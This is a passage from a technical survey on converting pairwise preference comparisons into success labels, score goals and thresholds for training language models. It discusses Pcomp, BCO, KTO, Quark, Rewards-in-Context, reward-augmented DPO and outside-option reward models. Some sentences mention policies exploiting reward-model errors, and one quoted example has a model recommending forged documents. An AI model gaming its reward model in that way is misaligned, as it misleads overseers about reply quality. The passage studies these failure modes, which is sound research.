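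These figures depend on discarding the pairs in the wrong order. A rater who sees a failure beside a success would normally pick the success, so a preference dataset keeps all 100 pairs. Feng and colleagues mention that a labeller could swap the outputs in a wrongly ordered pair, but their formula doesn't account for this. With swapping, a winner fails only if both outputs fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>2</sup>, and a loser succeeds with probability p<sup>2</sup>.

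| Base success rate | Winners that succeed (discarding) | Winners that succeed (swapping) | Losers that succeed (discarding) | Losers that succeed (swapping) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24% | 36% | 5% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 75% | 33% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 96% | 76% | 64% |

So even with perfect raters, most winners are failures when good outputs are rare, and most losers are successes when good outputs are common.

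### Correcting the labels with the base success rate

Feng and colleagues show how to train an accurate classifier from such pairs if p is known. Let ℓ(w, success) be the classifier's loss on the winner if the correct label is "success", and define the other terms in the same way, with l for the loser. For each pair, they compute

ℓ(w, success) + ℓ(l, failure) − p ℓ(w, failure) − (1 − p) ℓ(l, success)

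The first two terms are the naive loss, which treats every label as correct. The other two cancel the effect of the false labels. In the example with p = 0.2, the 84 winners include 20 successes and 64 failures, and the 84 losers include 4 successes and 80 failures. Subtracting 0.8 times the losers from the winners leaves 64 − 64 = 0 failures and 20 − 3.2 = 16.8 successes. Subtracting 0.2 times the winners from the losers removes all the successes. On average, the corrected loss therefore equals the loss under the true labels.

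If raters swap the outputs instead of discarding pairs, the cancellation needs different weights. ℓ(w, success) must be multiplied by 1 + p and ℓ(l, failure) by 2 − p. The two negative terms stay the same, and the total must be halved.

Feng and colleagues reduced four small datasets, three of them of handwritten digits, to two classes each and tested linear classifiers on them. They generated false labels at the rates their theory predicts, rather than collecting comparisons. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs.

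| Base success rate | Labels | USPS | Pendigits | Optdigits | CNAE-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Naive | 75.2% | 63.9% | 70.5% | 62.9% |
| 0.2 | Corrected | 92.2% | 86.7% | 88.1% | 80.6% |
| 0.5 | Naive | 91.3% | 76.1% | 83.4% | 77.3% |
| 0.5 | Corrected | 91.1% | 84.6% | 84.7% | 76.3% |
| 0.8 | Naive | 73.1% | 63.4% | 55.4% | 62.1% |
| 0.8 | Corrected | 89.9% | 88.3% | 87.4% | 84.0% |

The correction adds 17 to 32 percentage points at base rates of 0.2 and 0.8, but makes little difference at 0.5 on three of the four datasets. This is because naive training in effect treats successes and failures as equally common, and classes an output as a success whenever it is more likely to succeed than average. At a base rate of 0.2, an output with a 25% chance of success would be classed as a success, although it would probably fail. At 0.5, an output that is more likely to succeed than average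 is also more likely to succeed than to fail, so the threshold is already right.

The correction therefore requires p, which Feng and colleagues treat as known in their experiments. They point out that p could be calculated from the share of discarded pairs, p(1 − p), by someone who already knows whether p is above or below one half. But a preference dataset has no discarded pairs, so a developer would have to judge a sample of outputs individually to estimate p.

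Flexible models such as neural networks also overfit with this estimator. Its negative terms let training push the total loss below zero, even though a true loss can never be negative. Feng and colleagues got better results with neural networks by preventing the relevant parts of the loss from going negative.

That fix doesn't work reliably either. In *Binary Classification from Coupled Pairwise Labels*, Tate, Sugiyama and Uchida (2026) trained neural networks on eight datasets with p = 0.7, ordering every pair instead of discarding any. The plain Pcomp estimator reached accuracies of 67% to 80%, compared with 89% to 99.6% for training on true labels. If the test data had the same base rate, calling everything a success would score 70%. Preventing negative losses lowered accuracy on most datasets. Overfitting may explain some of these results, but the estimator's weights are also wrong for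 data in which every pair is ordered. When Tate and colleagues used a loss that also took into account whether the two items belonged to the same class, accuracy rose on all eight datasets, to between 73% and 90%. For language model outputs, raters would have to say whether the two replies fall on the same side of the standard, but not which side.

### When raters break the assumption

Human raters sometimes prefer a failure to a success. Suppose p = 0.2 and raters misjudge one in ten of the pairs that contain a success and a failure. If Feng and colleagues' procedure keeps the pairs that raters believe to be in the right order, the 84 winners now include about 18 successes and 66 failures, and the 84 losers include about 6 successes and 78 failures. Subtracting 0.8 times the losers no longer removes all the failures, which make up about 17% of what remains. A developer could adjust the weights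 if the error rate were known, but the comparisons directly provide neither that rate nor p.

Raters can also break the assumption without making a mistake. If a rater picks A over B because A is simpler, but only B is accurate, the rater has ranked a failure above a success when the goal is accuracy. The same choice fits the assumption when the goal is simplicity.

Another difficulty is that raters usually prefer the better of two successes, whereas Feng and colleagues assume that either is equally likely to win. Suppose every output has a precise quality, raters always choose the higher, and only the top 20% of outputs are good enough. Naive labels would teach a sufficiently flexible classifier to pass the top 50%, regardless of what share were good enough. The Pcomp correction with p = 0.2 would teach it to pass the top 40%, so half of the outputs it accepted would still be failures.

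### Why training on false labels can still work

For improving a language model, though, the labels don't have to be true. Jung and colleagues prove that for any reference point d,

−log σ(r<sub>w</sub> − r<sub>l</sub>) < −log σ(r<sub>w</sub> − d) − log σ(d − r<sub>l</sub>)

where r<sub>w</sub> and r<sub>l</sub> are the winner's and loser's scores. The left-hand side is the usual comparison loss, and the right-hand side is the loss from labelling the winner a success and the loser a failure. To see why the inequality holds, rewrite −log σ(z) as log(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). The right-hand side is then the logarithm of a product:

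log[(1 + e<sup>d − r<sub>w</sub></sup>)(1 + e<sup>r<sub>l</sub> − d</sup>)] = log[1 + e<sup>r<sub>l</sub> − r<sub>w</sub></sup> + e<sup>d − r<sub>w</sub></sup> + e<sup>r<sub>l</sub> − d</sup>]

Without the last two terms, this would be the comparison loss. Both terms are positive, so the loss from the labels is always larger than the comparison loss. Reducing the loss from the labels far enough must reduce the comparison loss too.

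Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 1. The comparison loss is then about 0.13, while the loss from the labels is about 0.63 if d = 2 and about 1.36 if d = 0 or d = 4. If the true standard were 4, both replies would fail and the "success" label on A would be false, but the inequality would still hold. The proof uses only the fact that A beat B, so it gives no grounds for treating d as a success threshold.

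The two extra terms are smallest when d is halfway between the two scores, which is why BCO uses a midpoint as its reference point. It uses one midpoint for the whole dataset, so the bound will be looser for prompts whose scores are unusually high or low. A small bound guarantees a small comparison loss, but when the bound stays large, the model that minimises it may rank replies differently from one trained directly on the comparisons.

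A similar argument applies to KTO. The inequality above implies that σ(r<sub>w</sub> − d)σ(d − r<sub>l</sub>) is smaller than σ(r<sub>w</sub> − r<sub>l</sub>). If both replies have a weight of 1 and the same reference point, KTO's loss on a split pair is therefore always larger than the probability, under the Bradley–Terry model with the same scores, that the rejected reply wins.

Jung and colleagues compared these methods with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which scores replies in the same way as BCO but trains on the comparison loss instead of success and failure labels. They used two datasets of pairs, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and UltraFeedback, and two base models, StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B. They measured how much each method raised a model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from its level before preference training.

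On the Anthropic data, KTO's improvement was only about half of DPO's. The classifier loss with d fixed at zero also did worse than DPO. Moving d to the midpoint improved the results considerably for both models and both datasets, and BCO then beat DPO with StableLM on the Anthropic data and with Mistral on UltraFeedback. Jung and colleagues describe BCO and DPO as on par overall. Ethayarajh and colleagues report better results for KTO, which matched or exceeded preference-based methods in their experiments on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. On either account, a model can learn about as much from split pairs as from whole pairs, at least with a suitable reference point.

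The bound assumes that the successes and failures come from the same pairs. If a developer discards some of the winners and losers, the remaining successes may, for example, be mostly about writing and the failures mostly about coding, and the model may learn to associate the labels with the topic. Jung and colleagues tested this by varying the share of prompts for which the model saw both replies. When the share was a quarter, KTO and an unadjusted version of BCO did worse than the starting model on the task that supplied the extra failures. The full version of BCO, which gives more weight to failures whose prompts resemble those of the successes, still did better than the starting model.

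### What a model can gain from the label "won"

The same output can win one comparison and lose another. When the InstructGPT raters ranked four replies, the second-best won two of its three comparisons and lost one. Labelling each pair separately therefore marks it a success twice and a failure once. These labels contradict each other if "success" means meeting a standard, but they are all true if it just means winning that comparison. With enough comparisons, the share of an output's labels that are successes estimates its win rate.

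A model that learns to write the kind of reply that won, as Chain of Hindsight and similar methods aim to do, can gain only a limited amount from this label. Let π(y) be the probability that the model produces reply y to a given prompt, and let W(y) be the probability that y beats a rival drawn from the same model. One of the two replies must win, and neither has an advantage before they are drawn, so the average win rate is one half. (A tie can count as half a win for each.) By Bayes' rule, the probability of y among the winners is

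P(y | won) = π(y)W(y) / ½ = 2W(y)π(y)

Since W(y) can't be greater than 1, training the model to imitate the winners exactly can at most double the probability of any reply. If the model produces a certain kind of excellent reply 1% of the time, it would produce it at most 2% of the time after training. With a perfect judge, the result is the same as drawing two replies and keeping the better one.

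If 20% of the model's replies succeed and raters never prefer a failure to a success, then by the earlier calculation 36% of the winners succeed, and so will 36% of the replies from a model that imitates them. Repeating the process with new samples and new comparisons would raise this to 59% after a second round and 83% after a third. Reusing the old comparisons would not help, because they contain only the original model's replies. The limit on improvement is relative to the model that wrote the pairs, so a weak model could improve by more if it learned from the winners among a stronger model's replies.

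This limit does not apply to KTO and BCO because they use the labels to move scores instead of reproducing the distribution of winners. With Jung and colleagues' setting of β = 0.1, a reply whose score rises by 1 relative to another becomes e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, times more probable relative to it. This allows much larger improvements but can also greatly magnify a preference based on a false label or a trivial difference. For methods that imitate labelled outputs, a more selective label raises the limit. For example, imitating only replies with reward scores in the top tenth could make a reply up to ten times as probable.

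## Turning reward-model scores into goals and thresholds

A reward model can supply more selective labels than "won" and "lost". A developer fits the model to comparisons, uses it to score every output, and treats the score as the goal. This provides the two functions that hindsight relabelling needs. The relabelling function returns the output's own score, just as the simulator returned the puck's position, and the satisfaction check tests whether that score meets a target. If vaccine reply B scores 1.2, it is a correct example for both the goal "score 1.2" and the goal "score at least 1".

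These labels are true by construction, but only as statements about the reward model's score. We can't tell from them whether a ten-year-old could follow a reply that scores 1.2.

### Score groups as tokens

The simplest version sorts all replies by score, divides them into, say, five groups of equal size, and gives each group a special token. The developer adds the matching token to each prompt and fine-tunes the model to predict the reply. To get a good reply later, they add the top group's token to the prompt. Lu, Welleck and colleagues introduced this method for language models as *Quark* in 2022. Quark repeats the cycle. The model writes new replies, a reward model scores them, and the program sorts them into groups again. As the replies improve, the top token comes to stand for higher scores.

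In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) instead marked passages of pretraining text with a "good" or "bad" token, depending on whether the passage's score exceeded a threshold. To generate text, they prompted the model with the "good" token.

If the program forms the five groups separately for each prompt, a model that imitates the top group exactly makes no reply more than five times as probable as before. If it sorts replies to all prompts together, a mediocre reply could receive the top token only because the undetermined constant for its prompt is high.

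Grouping scores into ranges can help, even though it discards information. In *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to write Python programs. When they described the goal as a range of scores, 73.1% of the model's programs passed the tests, compared with 63.0% when they gave the exact score to two decimal places. They attribute the difference to sparse data, since few training examples share any one exact score.

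### Several scores in one prompt

A single score doesn't show which attributes produced it. In Rewards-in-Context, Yang and colleagues keep the attributes separate by putting scores from several reward models into the prompt. Each reward model has its own scale, so they first adjust its scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the dataset. A helpfulness score of 1.0 then means a reply is one standard deviation more helpful than the average reply in the data.

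Someone also has to choose the target scores at generation. In Rewards-in-Context, the user gives each attribute a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and a formula converts the weights into targets. If the formula simply interpolated between the lowest score in an attribute's range at weight 0 and the highest at weight 1, two equally weighted attributes with ranges from −4 to 4 would each get a target of 0, which corresponds to only an average reply.

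Yang and colleagues instead ask for the maximum on every attribute whose weight is at least 1/N, where N is the number of attributes. For the others, the target is

N × w × (r<sub>max</sub> − r<sub>min</sub>) + r<sub>min</sub>

where w is the attribute's weight and r<sub>min</sub> and r<sub>max</sub> are the ends of its range. Equal weights now produce targets of 4 and 4, while weights of 0.7 and 0.3 produce 4 and 0.8. This worked better than the linear formula in their experiments.

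Few replies in the original data score highly on several attributes at once. In an optional second stage, the model therefore answers training prompts with the target set to the maximum for every attribute except one, which gets a random target. The program discards replies that fall below the 70th percentile on every attribute and fine-tunes the model on the rest.

Yang and colleagues tested Rewards-in-Context with Llama 2 7B on dialogues and summaries of Reddit posts. It achieved better combinations of scores than two reinforcement learning baselines. The first baseline trains a separate model for each set of weights, and the second averages the parameters of models trained on single attributes. In the dialogue experiment, Rewards-in-Context needed 54 GPU hours without its second stage and 153 with two rounds of it, while the first baseline needed 1,477 and the second 623. The reward models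 that supplied the training scores also evaluated the results, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would see an improvement too.

One published example gives reason for doubt. A user asks how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. The model recommends getting forged documents when all the weight is on helpfulness, and claims not to understand the question when all the weight is on harmlessness. The second response is harmless but not a good way to refuse.

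The method also did poorly when the attributes were positively correlated. For two pairs of attributes with correlations of 0.60 and 0.35, changing the weights produced no clear trade-off. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to follow mainly one score and ignore the other.

### Using each pair twice

The methods above train the model to imitate scored replies and make no further use of the comparisons. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, keep the pairs and add a target score g to the prompt. They then define a reward that depends on the target:

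R(x, y, g) = −(g − r(x, y))<sup>2</sup>

Suppose vaccine reply A scores 8 out of 10 and reply B scores 6. If the target is 8, A's reward is 0 and B's is −4, so A is preferred. If the target is 6, B's reward is 0 and A's is −4, so B is preferred. Each pair therefore becomes two training examples, one with the winner's score as the target and one with the loser's score as the target and the preference reversed. This is hindsight relabelling for comparisons, because B lost the original comparison but is the better answer to a request for a 6. The developer trains on both examples with DPO, then asks for a 10 when generating replies.

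Zhang and colleagues want to avoid two problems with ordinary DPO, which makes a rejected reply less probable even if it is nearly as good as the chosen one, and makes a chosen reply more probable even if it is poor. They confirmed the first problem on held-out data from UltraFeedback, where DPO substantially reduced the probability of rejected replies that had scored 5 or more. The reduction was smaller with the relabelled data.

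The table shows their main results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges the replies. The figures are win rates corrected for length. SPPO is a version of Gemma 2 that its developers had already trained on UltraFeedback.

| Starting model | Before training | DPO | DPO with target scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 19.7% | 18.8% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 20.9% | 21.5% | 31.2% |
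| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.8% | 28.7% | 31.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 49.2% | 50.7% | 59.3% |
| SPPO | 55.6% | 52.8% | 61.0% |

The differences were much smaller on six academic benchmarks. Target scores raised the average by 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points over DPO for four of the models and lowered it by 0.3 points for Mistral.

Using each pair twice doubles the dataset, but this doesn't explain the gains. Qwen still reached 29.6% with target scores on only half of the pairs, which gave it the same number of training examples as ordinary DPO. The benefit seems to come from the high-scoring losers. When Zhang and colleagues removed the examples built on them, Qwen's win rate fell from 31.2% to 29.4%, whereas removing those built on low-scoring losers raised it slightly, to 31.8%.

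The scores in these experiments were absolute ratings that GPT-4 had given to every UltraFeedback reply. Zhang and colleagues also tested scores derived from the pairs alone. They trained Qwen with DPO, measured how much more probable this made each reply, and used that change as the reply's score in a second run that started from the original model. The win rate was 32.6%, slightly higher than with GPT-4's ratings, but the result on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, was slightly lower (28.3 instead of 30.1). Comparisons can therefore supply useful targets without separate ratings. However, GPT-4's ratings had determined which reply won each pair, so these comparisons were probably more consistent than human ones would be.

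The finished model writes better replies when it is given a higher target score. When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen for scores of 10, 8 and 6, its win rates were 31.2%, 28.7% and 25.6%. Even with a target of 6, its length-corrected win rate was higher than that of ordinary DPO. But these win rates don't show whether GPT-4 would give a 6 to the replies written for a target of 6.

The squared difference also penalizes replies for exceeding the target. When the target is 8, a reply that scores 10 receives the same reward as one that scores 6, even though a person who asks for an 8 would usually be happy with a 10.

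### Training for scores above a threshold

Li and colleagues define each goal as a minimum score. They divide the scores into five groups, as Quark does, but a reply in the fourth group becomes an example for four goals, one for each threshold it passes. They then discard the goals with thresholds below the median, because nobody will ask for a poor reply at generation time. They also write the goal in words, for example as a request for a non-toxicity score greater than 0.80, with an explanation of the scale. They acknowledge that earlier work on "upside-down" reinforcement learning used goals of the form "at least this much reward".

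They tested the method on three tasks, and none of the feedback it learned from consisted of pairwise preferences:

- For non-toxic text, an automatic classifier called the Perspective API scored each reply.
- For code, the "Beyond Score" rated each program's efficiency against a set of reference solutions and gave 0 to programs that failed the tests.
- For recommendations of CDs and vinyl records, the feedback was Amazon customers' ratings from 1 to 5.

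The Beyond Score is relative to reference programs, not to a competing output that a rater saw. Li and colleagues constructed preference pairs only for baselines that need them, such as DPO. A developer could use scores from a comparison-trained reward model in the same way, but these experiments don't test that.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For toxicity, the model wrote five continuations of each prompt, and the figure is the score of the most toxic continuation, averaged over the prompts.

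| Method | Toxicity (lower is better) | Programs that pass | Beyond Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the best quarter | 0.139 | 72.3% | 0.563 |
| Score groups as tokens | 0.134 | 71.8% | 0.650 |
| Score groups in words | 0.129 | 73.1% | 0.662 |
| Thresholds as tokens | 0.125 | 76.4% | 0.676 |
| Thresholds in words | 0.115 | 77.7% | 0.714 |
| Quark | 0.107 | 81.3% | 0.730 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0.102 | 82.6% | 0.719 |

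DPO and KTO did worse than fine-tuning on the code task, with pass rates of 67.5% and 68.5%. For recommendations, Li and colleagues report NDCG@10, which is higher when highly rated items appear near the top of a list of ten. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score was 0.86% for fine-tuning and 1.49% for thresholds expressed in words. Quark and PPO did better than the threshold method because they could generate and score new replies, but they took roughly 40% to 100% longer to train.

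It isn't obvious why thresholds should help. The replies that pass the highest threshold are exactly the replies in the top group, so both methods use the same examples for the goal that matters at generation. Li and colleagues themselves prove that imitation keeps a model close to the average quality of its examples. If scores range from r<sub>min</sub> to r<sub>max</sub>, and ε is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the examples and the model's replies, then the model's average score differs from the examples' average by at most

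(r<sub>max</sub> − r<sub>min</sub>)√(ε/2)

If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the difference is at most 0.1. This result concerns prompts like those in the training data, and it also applies to the threshold method.

They think this is because training on several thresholds teaches the model how better replies differ from worse ones, and the model applies what it learned to new prompts. An additional test gives this some support. When they repeated the good replies as often as the threshold method does but left out the goals, the pass rate was only 72.7%, so the goals contributed something beyond the repetition.

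### Asking for more than the data contain

Once the model accepts a score as a goal, a developer may want to ask for a higher score than any training reply received. The training loss covers only goals that occurred in the data, so it doesn't determine what the model will do with such a request. The model may continue the trend from lower to higher scores or treat the unfamiliar number as noise.

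Li and colleagues multiplied their highest threshold by factors from 1.04 to 1.24, which would raise a threshold of 0.80 to between 0.83 and 0.99. As the factor increased, performance improved slightly and then declined. But the highest threshold is only the lower edge of the top group, so some training replies had presumably scored above 0.83. The test shows that the model can handle a slightly unfamiliar request, which is easier than writing a better reply than any it has seen.

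Rewards-in-Context makes more extreme requests. To avoid using outliers as targets, Yang and colleagues set each range by drawing 50,000 numbers from a normal distribution and taking the highest and lowest, which are usually around 4 and −4. If the scores are normally distributed, about one reply in 30,000 scores above 4 on a given attribute. If two attributes are also independent, about one in a billion scores above 4 on both, so the dataset of 160,000 dialogues almost certainly contains no example of the combination the method requests when the weights are equal. In Yang and colleagues' test with a single attribute, higher targets led to higher scores. An extreme target can therefore work as an instruction to score as high as possible, even if the model doesn't reach it.

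A reply that reaches the threshold might still not be good. The reward model learned from comparisons between ordinary replies, so its scores are least reliable for replies unlike those. A reply with an unprecedented score may be excellent, or it may exploit a mistake in the reward model, and the satisfaction check will accept it either way.

### Scores as the probability of being good

One way to reduce this risk is to stop rewarding a reply for exceeding the standard by ever more. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, do this by turning the score into a probability that the reply is "good". They choose a reference reply for each prompt and call another reply good if a rater would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is

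P(good) = σ(r − r<sub>ref</sub>)

where r is the reply's score and r<sub>ref</sub> is the reference's. The undetermined constant for the prompt cancels out in the difference, so the reference serves as an anchor.

Wang and colleagues use the logarithm of this probability, log σ(r − r<sub>ref</sub>), as the reward in reinforcement learning. This choice follows from the usual training objective, which maximises the average reward u minus a penalty, with weight γ, for moving away from the starting model π<sub>0</sub>. The best policy is then proportional to π<sub>0</sub>(y | x)e<sup>u/γ</sup>, which becomes π<sub>0</sub>(y | x)P(good) when u = log P(good) and γ = 1. By Bayes' rule, this is the distribution of the starting model's replies given that they are good. A model trained on quantile tokens is likewise trained to reproduce the distribution of replies in the top group. A smaller γ gives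 good replies more weight.

The logarithm also limits the benefit of very high scores. Suppose one reply would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With γ = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second reply's probability relative to the first by about ten, although a reward model can hardly tell the two apart reliably. With the transformed scores, the factor is only about 1.01.

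When there are several attributes, Wang and colleagues add up the transformed scores. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so if the judgements are independent for a given prompt and reply, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the reply is good on every attribute.

Suppose one explanation of vaccines beats the reference by 4 on simplicity but falls short by 4 on accuracy, while another matches the reference on both. Each explanation's raw margins sum to 0, so the first one's simplicity fully makes up for its inaccuracy. With the transformed scores, the first has a probability of σ(4) × σ(−4) ≈ 0.98 × 0.018 ≈ 0.018 of being good on both attributes, and the second has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, about 14 times as high.

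The exact probabilities are uncertain, partly because the size of the margins depends in part on how the developer constructed the comparison pairs. If all the margins were half as large, the first reply's joint probability would be about 0.10 instead of 0.018. The judgements of the two attributes may also depend on each other. If lenient raters call the second reply good on both attributes and strict raters call it good on neither, its joint probability is 0.5, not 0.25. With the original margins, the first reply's joint probability still can't exceed 0.018, because it can't be higher than the probability that the reply is accurate enough. The order of the two replies would therefore change only if raters who find the second reply simple enough almost always find it inaccurate, and vice versa.

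### Choosing the reference

For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. A refusal is a poor standard for helpfulness, so they sampled 64 replies to each prompt from the starting model and used the 85th percentile of their scores as the reference instead. They then trained two small predictors, one for the mean and one for the standard deviation of a prompt's scores, to estimate this percentile for other prompts.

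They tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using half of each dataset to train the reward models and the other half for reinforcement learning. The language model was a small version of Google's PaLM 2. To detect cases in which it merely exploited its reward models, they evaluated its replies with a larger reward model that was not used in its training. For the single attributes, they also evaluated the replies with a larger version of PaLM 2.

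For each attribute separately, the transformed scores gave higher win rates than raw scores at every distance from the starting model. Raw scores also encouraged two faults, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional, and the transformed scores reduced both.

For the combined task, a reply counted as a win if it scored above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Using the sum of transformed scores worked better than using the best weighted sum of raw scores, and it produced replies with more balanced scores on the two attributes. The advantage appeared even when the model had moved little from its starting point, where it rarely exploits the reward model, so Wang and colleagues attribute this part of the gain to requiring both attributes at once. When the model moved further, its performance under the raw scores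 got worse and the gap widened.

They also tested the two parts of the transformation separately on helpfulness. Subtracting r<sub>ref</sub> without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because it shifts all of a prompt's scores by the same amount. Using the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero did worse than leaving the scores alone, so treating a score of zero as the standard can make results worse.

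But a percentile is also a convention. On every prompt, about 15% of the starting model's replies score above the 85th percentile, however good or bad the model is. On a prompt about vaccines, some replies would count as good even if all of them got the facts wrong, and most would not count as good even if nearly all were correct and clear. "Good" means better than usual for this model, so the developer has in effect chosen the base success rate instead of measuring it.

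For the combined task, Wang and colleagues lowered the helpfulness reference to the median when picking the best of several samples and to the 75th percentile for reinforcement learning. They explain that a lower reference makes an attribute easier to satisfy and shifts optimisation towards the other, so the references act as weights. This is a sensible way to tune an optimiser, but a reply at the 80th percentile would count as good in one experiment and not in another.

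The refusal is closer to a real standard, because "at least as harmless as declining to answer" means the same thing whichever model wrote the replies. But it would be a bad standard when someone describes symptoms of a heart attack, since declining to answer could do harm. A reference reply can define success in the ordinary sense only if someone has judged it to be barely good enough.

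## Asking raters for an absolute judgement alongside the comparison

Raters can show how good a reply must be to be acceptable if the developer lets them reject both replies. Economists call this an outside option. When they model how people choose between two cars, they include the option of buying neither. Otherwise, the model could predict each car's share of sales but not how many people will buy a car.

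Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, apply this idea to reward models, using the economist Daniel McFadden's model of choice. Each reply has a score, R. A random error affects how the rater sees each reply and the option of rejecting them all, and the rater picks whichever then looks best. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the probability that the rater picks reply i is

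P(i) = e<sup>R<sub>i</sub></sup> / (1 + Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>R<sub>j</sub></sup>)

The sum covers every reply the rater sees. The model sets the score of rejection to zero, so rejection contributes e<sup>0</sup> = 1 to the denominator and has a probability of 1/(1 + Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>R<sub>j</sub></sup>). Among raters who pick one of two replies, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

The table applies it to the vaccine replies, first with scores of 3 and 1 and then with both scores lowered by 4.

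| Scores of A and B | Pick A | Pick B | Reject both | Share for A among those who pick a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 84% | 11% | 4% | 88% |
| −1 and −3 | 26% | 4% | 71% | 88% |

A developer can distinguish these two cases using the rejection rate, but not from comparisons alone. Each score is now the logarithm of P(i)/P(reject), a ratio the developer can estimate, so adding a constant to every score would no longer fit the data. Because raters can reject replies to any prompt, the rejection rate also determines the separate constant for each prompt without comparisons between prompts.

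The individual answers also provide incomplete goal labels. If a rater rejects both replies, that labels both as failures. If the rater picks A, that labels A as acceptable but leaves B unlabelled, since B may be either nearly as good as A or useless.

A score of zero means that a rater who sees only this reply would accept it half the time. But the acceptance rate depends on how many replies the rater sees. A rater would reject a single reply with a score of −1 about 73% of the time, but a rater shown ten such replies would reject them all only 21% of the time. The model gives each reply an independent chance of appealing to the rater, which would be wrong if the ten replies were nearly identical. Rho and Lee consider this assumption tolerable for their setting.

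### Stopping when a reply is good enough

Rho and Lee use the zero to decide when to stop sampling. Ordinary best-of-N sampling always returns the highest-scoring reply, even if all N are bad. On difficult prompts, a larger N also gives the reward model more chances to overrate a bad reply.

The method draws replies in batches and, after each batch, checks the best reply so far against a threshold. If that reply passes, the program returns it and stops. If no reply has passed after the last batch, the program can return nothing, for example so that a human can answer instead.

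The threshold has to rise with the number of replies. Suppose 2% of the replies to difficult prompts score above zero by mistake. The chance that at least one of 16 replies does so is 1 − 0.98<sup>16</sup>, or about 28%. To bring this back to 2%, Rho and Lee look for the threshold τ at which

F(τ)<sup>N</sup> = F(0)

where F(τ) is the share of replies to difficult prompts that score at most τ. They count a prompt as difficult if a statistical test on 150 sampled replies indicates that fewer than 5% would score above zero. In their experiment, the threshold was 0.26 for 4 replies, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32.

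The experiment used simulated raters instead of humans. A small language model, Gemma 3 270M, wrote continuations of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier gave each continuation a true score between −1 (negative) and 1 (positive). For each simulated choice, Rho and Lee added Gumbel noise to the scores of two continuations and to a score of zero for rejecting both, then recorded the option with the highest total. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices. The noise was large compared with the scores, so the simulated rater would accept one of the continuations 42% of the time even if both were as negative as possible.

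With ordinary best-of-N sampling, false acceptances rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32. The table compares the N = 32 result with two versions of the new method, both of which draw up to two batches of 16.

| Method | False acceptances | Unacceptable cases accepted | Acceptable cases accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 | 210 | 54.1% | 95.4% |
| Batches, raised thresholds | 63 | 15.8% | 65.7% |
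| Batches, threshold of zero | 225 | 54.0% | 95.4% |

The raised thresholds reduced false acceptances by 70%, but the method then turned away about a third of the acceptable cases. With the threshold at zero, the average time per prompt fell from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, a saving of 23%, without any reduction in false acceptances. The improvement in reliability therefore came from the stricter thresholds, not from splitting the sample into batches. (The published counts add up to 2,000 for each method although the test set had 1,000 prompts, so the percentages may be a better guide than the counts.)

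Rho and Lee warn developers not to balance the data by discarding rejections. Suppose raters reject 60% of pairs and pick each reply in 20%, and a developer resamples the data so that each outcome makes up a third. The learned scores all rise by

log((1/3)/0.2) − log((1/3)/0.6) = log 3 ≈ 1.10

A reply with a true score of −1 would then receive about 0.1 and count as acceptable. The share of rejections determines the zero point, so changing that share moves it.

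### "Neither response is valid"

Some preference datasets already let raters reject both replies. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), for example, raters could answer "Neither response is valid". According to Rho and Lee, its developers excluded these answers before training, so the scores were still determined only up to a constant.

Even if a developer keeps such answers, what zero means depends on the instructions to raters. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), raters should reject both replies only when both have egregious problems and deserve a helpfulness rating of 1 or 2. If both replies follow the prompt without a critical error, the rater must choose one, even if both could be much better. A reward model trained on these answers would learn to recognise replies without egregious problems, which is a low standard for a success label.

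*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) sets a higher standard than the HelpSteer3 instructions. Raters use "Tie" only when two replies are of comparably high quality, and "Both Fail" when neither adequately addresses the request or both contain significant errors, such as made-up statistics. In the vaccine pair, A makes a false claim and B is far too difficult for a child, so a rater could reasonably choose "Both Fail" under these guidelines but pick A under HelpSteer3's.

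Developers also have to separate rejection from indecision. *DPO Unchained* (2025) notes that a person may decline to choose because two options are hard to compare, even if both meet a minimum standard. A rater who can't weigh A's simplicity against B's accuracy might skip the pair without meaning to call either reply a failure. If the only alternative to choosing is a "neither" button, the data will mix rejections with indecision.

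### Safe RLHF's cost model

A more direct approach is to ask raters to label every reply. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) does this for harm. Raters first label each reply as safe or harmful, and a reply counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. They then compare replies to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness comparisons and the labels train a cost model, which gives each reply a number C that should be positive for harmful replies and negative for safe ones. For a pair in which raters ranked reply h as more harmful than reply m, the loss is

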